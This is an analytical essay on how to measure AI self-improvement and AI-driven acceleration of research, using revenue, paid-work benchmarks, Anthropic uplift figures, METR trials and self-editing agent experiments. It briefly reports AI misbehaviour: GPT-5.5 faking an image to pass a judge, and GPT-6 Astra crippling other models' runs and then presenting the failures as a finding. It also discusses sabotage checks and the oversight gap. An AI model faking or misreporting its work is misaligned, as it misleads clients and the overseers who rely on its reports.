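| Quantity | What the edit changes | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of work AI can do | More test projects meet a client's standard | Days or weeks |
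| Developer's revenue | Architects buy more of the product or pay more for it | Months after release |
| Productivity and GDP | Firms draw more plans with the same staff | Years |
| Energy use | Data centres grow, and perhaps construction does too | Years, if the change is ever visible |

If the developer never releases the agent, only the first quantity can register the improvement directly.

### What customers pay

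Todd's favourite "benchmark" in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is revenue, because it is the hardest to game. Companies that pay more for AI are probably getting more useful work from it. Revenue has no maximum score, and it reflects how much customers value speed, accuracy and reliability. It also pays for more compute, which is an input to further progress.

Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026, it was growing at a rate equivalent to 8-fold a year. The total grew faster because Anthropic's share of it rose. Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year, compared with 3- to 4-fold for OpenAI.

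In a hypothetical case, Company A starts with revenue of 100 and triples it every year. Company B starts with revenue of 10 and multiplies it by 10 every year.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 | – |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 400 | 3.6× |
| 2 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 4.8× |
| 3 | 2,700 | 10,000 | 12,700 | 6.7× |

The total's growth accelerates every year although neither company's does. Todd said the real question was whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it had few customers left to win from OpenAI. Anthropic's own growth did also speed up for a while. Its revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold (3⁴ = 81). Todd doubted that this could last, because there was not enough compute to serve so many customers.

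Market share can exaggerate an improvement, but competition can also hide one by pushing prices down. Suppose a developer sells a million tasks a month at $10 each. A self-modification makes the tasks much cheaper to run, rivals make similar savings, and the price falls to $4. The developer now must sell 2.5 million tasks a month to earn the same $10 million. If customers want only 2 million a month, revenue falls by a fifth even though the AI is better and does twice as much work.

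Reported revenue also depends on accounting methods. If a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud company that keeps $20, the developer might count either $100 or $80 as revenue. Switching from the second method to the first would raise these reported sales by a quarter, even if customers bought no more. Annualised revenue, usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, can overstate yearly sales if that month was unusually good. Revenue is therefore most informative when the same company counts it the same way over several years.

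### Paid work as a test

Researchers can avoid much of this by giving an AI work that somebody once paid for and asking whether the client would accept the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 such projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including animations, product designs, floor plans and data analysis. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, and completing all of them would earn $143,991. Three human evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and decide by majority vote.

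The index has three measures that bear on economic value. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional. Dollars earned is what the professionals charged for those projects. "Autoflation" is the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of the whole bundle when the buyer picks the cheapest acceptable option for each project:

autoflation = 1 − (cost of the bundle with the cheapest options / cost with people only)

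In a hypothetical bundle, people charge $100 for a logo, $200 for a video and $700 for a 3D model. An agent can make the logo for $10 and the video for $250, but it fails to make the 3D model. The table compares two possible self-modifications. One halves the agent's costs, and the other lets it complete the 3D model for $300.

| Measure | Before | After halving costs | After learning 3D modelling |
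|---|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Dollars earned | $300 | $300 | $1,000 |
| Autoflation | 9% | 17% | 49% |

Only autoflation reflects the lower costs. The other two measures, the share of projects completed and the money earned, can also rank agents differently. In the first tests, Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the real projects and GPT-5 only 1.7%, but GPT-5's were worth more in total, $1,180 compared with $858. The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects and earned 1.2% of the money.

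According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best automation rate by July 2026 was Claude Fable 5's 15.8%, followed by 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the rise since 2025 came from a better setup, which gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other two models. Since half of the original projects cost $200 or less, an agent that spends its whole budget may save the client very little.

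Judging the work is difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older AI models. The judge then put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human judges gave. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't resemble its 3D model, which a judge would have to open to notice the difference. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help compare versions of an agent but not estimate how much paid work they can do.

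The results also limit the use of time horizons outside software. On these projects, agents were no less likely to succeed when the work took a person longer. Agents could finish some digital art that takes a person hours, but not some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

### Which work should count?

Two tests of paid or professional work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, can give opposite impressions of AI's ability. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Experts devised the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a human's. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, report that GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat the human work on 74% of the tasks as of February 2026. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was then about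 4%.

Much of the gap comes from the type of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, whereas the Remote Labor Index has more work with pictures, video and sound, which models handle less well. Task length may matter too, though it did not predict success within the Remote Labor Index. A 74% score also leaves limited room for improvement, so a test of economic value can reach its maximum while the economy can still grow.

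Both tests give the AI a complete brief and all the files it needs, and neither lets it ask the client questions. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring and team management because they depend on interaction. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but they think near-perfect scores would mean people delegate more tasks, not that AI can replace whole jobs.

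In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of GDP. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that many tasks no longer justify paying for the best model. Their own test has 206 tasks in fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and recursive self-improvement. This is a sensible way to track the best models, but it can't measure how much AI is worth to the economy as a whole. Their point also weakens the claim that economic measures are hard to saturate, because once a cheap model writes a routine letter well enough, a better model adds no value to that letter.

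A fixed set of projects also becomes dated as clients change what they ask for. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. An agent could therefore automate many of the old projects while people earn money from new ones that aren't in the test.

### Why better scores can leave output unchanged

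Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, such as designing graphics, writing short reports and planning research. Each of six models received about as much background as a new employee, plus a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. A manager who relied on Astra's report would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even if the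 rest of it was good.

In November, Epoch compared six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees, although those two lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch is one small organisation, so its tasks are not representative of office work in general, but they include planning and interpreting experiments, which self-improving AI would need to do well.

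Hong and colleagues use these results to explain why AI's economic effects lag behind its benchmark scores. Partly correct work can help, but somebody has to find and fix the mistakes. Once a model meets the full standard, people can hand the task over. Epoch has already begun handing over basic charts, and it removed that task from the test. If Epoch keeps removing solved tasks, the test's average score will understate how much of Epoch's work AI has taken over.

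The threshold also means that economic output can speed up while capability grows at a steady rate. Suppose an AI meets 85% of the requirements on each of ten tasks and gains 5 percentage points every quarter. People can't hand over any of the tasks in the first two quarters, but they can hand over all ten in the third.

GDP and productivity respond later still, because firms have to adopt the AI and reorganise their work around it. The effect may also be hard to see. If AI halves the time needed for tasks that make up 4% of all working hours, the economy needs 2% fewer hours for the same output. Spread over five years, that is about 0.4% a year, which a recession or a change in energy prices could easily obscure. GDP can also rise before AI has helped anyone, because building a data centre counts as output.

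### Energy use and a threefold acceleration

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute looked for unmistakable economic signs. In a pilot study described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, they asked eight AI forecasting specialists and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. Such an acceleration would occur if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. In the earlier example, effective compute grew 9-fold a year, so tripling the pace would mean 729-fold growth a year.

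This definition already included economic value, because it relied on a hypothetical panel of experts who would compare two models' economic value to judge whether they performed equally well.

METR then asked about the consequences, including whether the world's energy consumption would double or halve within a year and whether COVID-scale disasters would become more likely. It chose these as broad proxies for a transformed society, with a doubling indicating extremely rapid growth and a halving indicating instability.

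The specialists gave a median probability of 20% to the threefold acceleration, and the superforecasters gave 8%. The two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%, when asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. They disagreed about the consequences, with the specialists' median above 18% for each of the four extreme events in the study and the superforecasters' below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Many specialists took rapid progress to mean that AI could do nearly anything people can, whereas superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention. The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, some of whose estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

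The disagreement makes energy use a weak test of self-improvement. A sudden doubling would be strong evidence that something extraordinary had happened. But if the superforecasters are right, energy use would almost certainly not double even after a tenfold acceleration, so a normal year would be hardly any evidence that no such acceleration had occurred. Self-improvement can also reduce energy use. An AI that halves the energy needed per answer lowers the total unless people ask for at least twice as many answers.

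### Research that sells nothing

If a laboratory built a system that doubled the pace of its research and kept that system for internal use, revenue would not rise at first. It could fall if the laboratory moved chips from paying customers to research. Sales would rise only when the laboratory released a product that the research had made possible, and by then the system might have helped to build several successors.

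Compute prices could give an earlier sign, because research agents need chips whether or not they sell anything. If AI workers become more valuable, companies should be willing to pay more for the chips that run them. A chip that rented for about $2 an hour could run roughly ten workers at the level of GPT-5, so the price could rise a lot. Todd notes that compute prices had historically fallen by about 30% a year but rose by 30% over four months around the start of 2026. A chip shortage or a popular new product would also raise prices, though, and Todd suspects that Anthropic's coding tools may have caused this increase.

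The laboratory itself could put a minimum value on the system. If it gives up $1 billion in sales to run research agents on its own chips, it presumably expects their work to be worth at least that much. That figure would reflect the managers' expectations, which could be wrong. Outsiders would also need to know how the company divides its compute, which Anthropic declined to let METR check.

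## If AI speeds up researchers, does AI progress speed up as much?

AI progress speeds up by less than the researchers do. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and part of the progress comes from larger training runs that would happen anyway. If AI made every researcher at a laboratory four times as fast, overall progress would be about 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast, according to a range of estimates. It is also unclear how much faster AI has made researchers. Estimates for Anthropic in the spring of 2026 ranged from about 1.5 to 4 times as fast.

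### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic has released more numbers about its own research work than most companies. They measure different things.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | More than 80% (May 2026) | Lines added to the company's main codebase that it can trace to Claude |
| Code output per person | 8× (second quarter of 2026) | Lines a typical engineer adds per day, compared with 2024 |
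| Share of research led by AI | 26% (September 2026) | AI R&D work that Claude "leads" |
| Staff survey | 4×, median (March 2026) | Output with Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI |
| Informal staff polls | 12×, average (October 2026) | How much faster the best internal model makes people at their own work |

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. If instructing Claude and checking its work takes an engineer as long as typing the code would have, Claude can write all of the code without saving any time. The share also depends on which code is counted. Anthropic notes that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code.

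Together, the first two rows suggest that 80% is too low for Claude's share of the code. If people wrote the other 20% of an eightfold output, each would be writing 1.6 times as much code by hand as in 2024, which is implausible for engineers who now mostly direct and review. Anthropic says that its tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and that the other 20% includes files that other software generated.

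Code output is closer to a measure of speed, but it doesn't account for quality. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the 26% figure alongside three measurements of the pace of AI development. The 26% is also a share of work, and it depends on what counts as leading and on how the company divides research into pieces. Suppose the pieces that Claude leads used to take up 26% of researchers' time and now take none. The researchers could then do 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as much of everything else. The gain would be smaller if they still had to supervise Claude, and larger if Claude also helped with the work that people lead.

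### Asking researchers how much faster they are

The March survey asked 130 members of Anthropic's research teams about the kinds of projects they would have worked on even without AI. This wording matters because AI also leads people to take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. If nobody would have spent four years on the fixes, they were worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time.

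In its own survey, METR (2026) drew this distinction by asking separately about speed (the difference in how long tasks take) and value (the difference in what the respondent's team or managers would find valuable). Speed can rise much more than value if people use AI for tasks that hardly matter.

Respondents can also misjudge their speed. Anthropic expected that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than the median answer of 4. METR (2026) was more critical of a survey used in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the level of risk. Its objections included the small sample, the coarse questions, the framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

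The 12-fold average is weaker evidence than the March survey. According to Brinsa, staff answered informal Slack polls by clicking on emoji. A few very high answers can also raise an average well above what most people report. If nine people report a speed-up of 3 and one reports 93, the average is 12 but the median is 3. The change from 4 in March to 12 in October doesn't show that uplift tripled, because the two figures come from different questions and different kinds of average.

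Self-reports can also be too low. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), points out that people get used to their tools and expect more from them. Researchers may also leave out a task that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

### METR's trials

In early 2025, METR recruited experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each of their tasks, whether they could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took them nearly 20% longer with AI. The result is now out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, since the models were far weaker and some of the developers were new to such tools. It is still the best-known evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI is saving them time.

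METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. By February 2026 it no longer trusted the method, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who took part sometimes held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to join.

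Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take four hours without AI. With AI, the first takes one hour and the second takes three and a half. AI makes the developer 1.78 times as fast on the two together (8 / 4.5). If the developer keeps the first task out of the trial because doing it without AI would waste time, the measured speed-up is only 1.14 (4 / 3.5).

Timing also became unreliable. A developer who runs three agents on three tasks at once may finish them all in three hours. The log then records three hours for each task, although the developer spent an average of only one hour on each. METR concluded that the newer models probably sped developers up materially, and by more than its raw data suggested, but it could not say by how much.

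METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) is a pilot in which no one had to work without AI. All participants tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (extra training of an existing model). They had eight hours of active working time and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

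Because everybody has the same task, nobody can inflate the result by taking on extra work of little value. But the 1.8 compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, not with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast, but we can't tell from the pilot whether 1.5 is right. Speeding up a script is also easy to check, and AI does best at that kind of work. The pilot measured hours of human effort, so a participant could save hours by having the agent use more compute.

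### What eight times as much code implies

Without a trial, one can try to work backwards from the code. Thomas Kwa of METR did this in July 2026, in a note with which some colleagues disagree. He starts from a common economic formula for work that combines two inputs, here code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, planning experiments and writing:

researcher uplift = M^β

M is the factor by which code output has grown, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or 2.83. The formula assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of the job.

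It also assumes that code can stand in for other work to a moderate degree. For example, a researcher might write code to test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is 1 in the formula above. Kwa varied this elasticity while holding code output at eight times the old level.

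| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The coding speed-up varies enormously down the table, but the uplift hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have all the code they can use and spend most of their time on other work. To produce eight times as much code in the time left, they would have to code extremely fast, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough. A larger speed-up raises the uplift and poorer substitution lowers it. These two effects almost cancel when code output has grown about eightfold, but they would cancel less closely for a much larger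 or smaller increase.

Kwa considers the top row implausible because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time on code. The data also rule out an elasticity of zero, which would mean that each piece of code is useful only with a fixed amount of other work. In that case, researchers who had split their time evenly between code and other work could at most double their code output, however fast coding became.

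The share of time spent on coding before AI makes much more difference. Kwa sets it at 50%, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, and admits to substantial uncertainty. The first formula gives an uplift of 1.87 at 30% and 4.29 at 70%.

The lines themselves may also be worth less than before. Kwa considers several ways this could happen:

- AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. In a version of the model that allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.
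- AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. At a factor of 1.83, Anthropic's real output has grown 4.4-fold, and the same version of the model gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.
- Researchers may write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching their own experiments. They may also spend more time on coding simply because it has become more fun.

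Longer code probably can't explain most of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters. Kwa doubts that Claude's code became much wordier in those six months.

If AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimated uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's best guess for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5.

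Anthropic has tried to measure one part of the other work, choosing what to do next. It took 129 real sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher chose poorly, and on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. Models are getting better at choosing the next step, but on this evidence researchers could not simply leave that choice to them.

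Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the uplift from Mythos Preview much lower, at 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. The post's author has low confidence in these figures, but thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would also choose something nearer 1.5 than 4. If researcher uplift is that low, most of the extra code must have contributed very little to research.

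### From doubled progress back to labour

Ajeya Cotra works in the opposite direction. She starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026 and asks how much faster the researchers must have become, which requires an assumption at each step.

1. **AI doubles the pace of progress.** This assumes that METR's estimate is right and that AI caused the whole increase. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI.
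2. **Efficiency improves 2 to 3 times as fast.** The earlier arithmetic gave 2.5 to 3 times, on the assumption that training compute keeps growing at its usual rate. Cotra widens the range to allow for doubts about the size and cause of the speed-up.
3. **Researchers do 4 to 9 times as much work.** Cotra assumes that labour and the compute for experiments matter equally, so that the pace of efficiency gains is √(labour × compute). If AI changes only the labour, it has to rise by the square of 2 to 3.
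4. **After several months, the figure is about 10.** Researchers find the easier improvements first, and a faster pace uses them up sooner. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to supply the extra work.

An invented example shows how quickly the last step can matter. Suppose efficiency normally triples every year, and each tripling means that the next one needs three times as much research input (labour and compute combined). If labour alone has to provide the extra input, doubling the pace takes 4 times the usual labour at first (2²). After six months, the laboratory has made a full year's gains, and its problems are √3 = 1.73 times as hard as they would have been at the normal pace. Keeping up the double pace now takes 2 × 1.73 = 3.46 times the usual research input, and therefore 12 times the usual labour (3.46²). After a year at double pace, it takes 36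 times the usual labour. If each tripling made the next only 1.73 times as hard, the labour requirement would take a year to reach 12 times the usual amount. Cotra calls her figure of 10 very uncertain.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift in this sense to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, so that they think, read, talk and type ten times as fast. Ten people working side by side get less done than one person working ten times as fast, because they have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have reached the same speed by hiring more people, no matter how many.

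### If experiments need more compute

The assumption that labour and compute matter equally has a large effect on the answer. More generally, the pace of efficiency gains can be written as

pace = labour^w × compute^(1 − w)

where w is the weight of labour. If experiments depend more on compute, w is lower, and it takes more labour to reach the same pace.

| Weight of labour | Labour needed for 2× efficiency gains | Labour needed for 3× |
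|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.8× | 5.2× |
| 1/2 (Cotra's assumption) | 4× | 9× |
| 1/3 | 8× | 27× |
| 1/4 | 16× | 81× |

Cotra finds that her figure of 10 fits the staff polls surprisingly well. The table weakens this support for her figure, because reasonable changes to one assumption give answers from under 3 to over 80, even if ideas don't get harder to find. The staff also answered by clicking on an emoji, and may have meant something other than living ten times as fast.

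The formula also assumes that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute, which may be wrong. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 1, and equal weights, three times the labour makes efficiency gains only 1.5 times as fast, and even unlimited labour can't do more than double them. Faster researchers alone could then not double overall progress. If METR's estimate is right, AI must also be reducing the compute that experiments need or making them more informative, for example by picking better experiments or catching bugs before they waste a run.

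We can also apply the same reasoning forwards, starting from the uplift estimates. The last column below uses Cotra's square root and assumes that better algorithms normally account for half of all progress. It leaves out the fact that ideas are getting harder to find, which would lower every figure.

| Estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic | Uplift | Pace of efficiency gains | Pace of overall progress |
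|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, spring 2026 | 1.55× | 1.24× | 1.12× |
| Kwa, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5× | 1.58× | 1.29× |
| Staff survey, March 2026 | 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| Staff polls, October 2026 | 12× | 3.46× | 2.23× |

Other formulas give higher estimates. Redwood Research expects a fourfold uplift to make overall progress 1.75 times as fast. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that raises labour to the power of 0.55, which gives a figure of 2.14 for the same uplift.

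In the table, only the polls produce a doubling. If uplift was about 2.5 in the spring and 10 in October, it quadrupled within months. That would be very fast, though not absurd for a company with stronger models in private use, since moving from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 multiplied uplift by 1.8 in METR's pilot. The spring estimates may also have been too low, or AI may contribute less to the doubling than METR thinks. Data on how researchers spend their time and how Anthropic divides its compute would help decide between these explanations.

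### Measures beyond speed

Chan and colleagues propose that companies collect such data regularly, and they suggest 14 measures. They argue that capability tests are not enough, because most cover software engineering and leave out choosing research ideas. A test also can't show whether a laboratory actually relies on the AI, or what happens to the rest of the organisation when it does.

| Where the data come from | Measures |
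|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's results on AI research tasks; AI alone compared with people and mixed teams; the share of staged sabotage attempts that the company's checks catch; tests for behaviour its developers did not intend; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given result |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; real attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
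| Company records | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its compute; compute's share of research spending; actions that AI may take without approval |

Several of these measures are hard to interpret alone. A company that automates research might need fewer researchers, but it might also hire more, because people become more valuable while they do the parts that AI can't. Compute's share of spending rises when AI replaces staff, but also when chips get more expensive. The division of compute is more direct evidence. If research agents do more of the work, more of the research compute should go to running models, as OpenAI reported in July 2026.

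Many of the measures concern oversight, which Chan and colleagues define as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Their "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Faster research can widen this gap even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do.

Suppose a laboratory used to make 1,000 code changes a week, of which 4% had defects. People reviewed every change and caught 80% of the 40 defects, so 8 got through. The laboratory now makes 8,000 changes a week, and only 2% have defects. Reviewers have time for 2,000 of these changes, in which they catch 32 of 40 defects. They miss the other 8, and the 120 defects in the unreviewed changes also get through. The rate of defects has halved, but 128 now get through each week instead of 8.

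AI can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. If an automated reviewer caught a third of the defects in the work that nobody read in the example, 88 would still get through. Chan and colleagues propose that a real company find out which way the gap is moving by taking random samples of AI-produced work and recording what kind of review each item had, what defects turned up later and how long they took to find.

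They would also compare safety teams with the teams that make models more capable. Safety research may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure, especially if an AI hides its misbehaviour. A laboratory could then report a single high figure for researcher uplift while its safety work fell further behind. Asking staff the same questions team by team would be an easy way to detect this, though the answers would have the usual weaknesses of self-reports.

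Companies may not want to publish much of this. Details of how they make high-stakes decisions could help competitors, and a record of attempted sabotage could put off customers. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive measures, possibly with totals for the whole industry. They also suggest that outside researchers use public sources to estimate headcounts and compute use.

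## Has the system become better at making further improvements?

Some agents that edit their own scaffolds have become better at improving agents, even in a field new to them. The best-controlled experiment covers one change of field and 50 rounds of edits. The evidence is much weaker for systems that change their weights, for robots and for whole laboratories.

### Why some researchers count nothing else

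*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls self-improvement recursive only if the improver, the part that proposes and selects changes, also gets better. Liu and colleagues require this too. The reason is that gains can compound when the improver gets better. An improver that never changes might add 5 points a round while the easy gains last, whereas one that improves might add 5, then 6, then 8.

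This strict view identifies the right mechanism but doesn't measure how much it matters. An improver that raises its gain from 5 points a round to 5.01 satisfies the definition, and a fixed improver can still produce a very capable agent. The size of the recursive gain is therefore more informative than whether there is one.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine on the assumption that an agent that codes better will also make better changes to its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption. They compared each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants, using the family trees from finished searches.

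In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The measure that Wang and colleagues propose, clade metaproductivity (CMP), is

CMP(a) = expected score of the best agent in a's clade when the search ends

They prove that a search with exact CMP values could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, if proofs cost nothing and only the final agent's score matters. In practice nobody knows the exact values, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates them from the tests so far:

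estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in a's clade / tests taken in a's clade

Suppose one agent passes 4 of 10 tests and its children pass 14 of 20, which gives a combined estimate of 60% (18/30). Another passes 5 of 10, but its children pass only 7 of 20, which gives 40% (12/30). A search guided by the agents' own scores would favour the second, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on the first. It adds some randomness so that it sometimes chooses agents that have taken few tests. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that fails early.

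The table shows how well each guide predicted the best descendant's score. A correlation of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than chance. In the weighted columns, agents with more tests count more. SICA is another self-improving coding agent that, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, relies on agents' own scores.

| Search and its guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
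|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, clade estimate | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant so that the clade estimate would not include the result it was meant to predict. The agent's own score is a weak predictor, and the clade estimate is only slightly better on the unweighted SWE-bench figures. Each row comes from a different search with a different family tree, which may explain some of the differences.

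All three searches started from the same agent and ran up to 800 tests. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent scored 40.0%, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 53.3%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent scored 56.7%, a lead of two tasks. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 30.5% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 27.1%. The difference in computing time was much larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231 and 2,385, though part of this difference comes from running many edits and tests at once.

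A longer run of 8,000 tests raised the score on all of SWE-bench Verified from 53.2% to 61.4%. On unseen tasks from the related SWE-bench Lite, the final agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. Ren and colleagues later found that little of the machine's gain on one benchmark carried over to two others, so the machine can overfit like its predecessor.

CMP is a good guide for a search, but it doesn't isolate recursive gain, because it measures how good the descendants become, not how much they improve on the original agent. An agent that scores 60% and whose descendants reach 61% has a higher CMP than one that scores 30% and whose descendants reach 55%. To measure the ability to improve, researchers have to separate the improver from the agent it starts with.

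### Testing an improver in a new field

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates doing a task from improving the system that does it. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what to improve, and the agents could not change it. That step was also specific to coding. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, does not get better at editing its own code as a result.

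To compare meta agents, the researchers measured

imp@k = test score of the best agent made in k rounds − test score of the starting agent

The meta agent can't edit itself during this test, so the result measures how good it was at making improvements at the start. The hyperagents had first practised on two other tasks, predicting whether conferences accepted papers and designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. They were then tested in a new field, grading solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. The table gives the median of five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

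| Parts taken from the practised hyperagent | imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. During practice, it had written a tool for tracking scores across rounds and a memory for lessons from earlier edits. In one entry, it recorded that its most accurate paper reviewer was too harsh and planned to combine that reviewer with a more balanced one. The researchers had also adapted a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand to the same two jobs, but its agents brought no benefit, with an imp@50 of 0.

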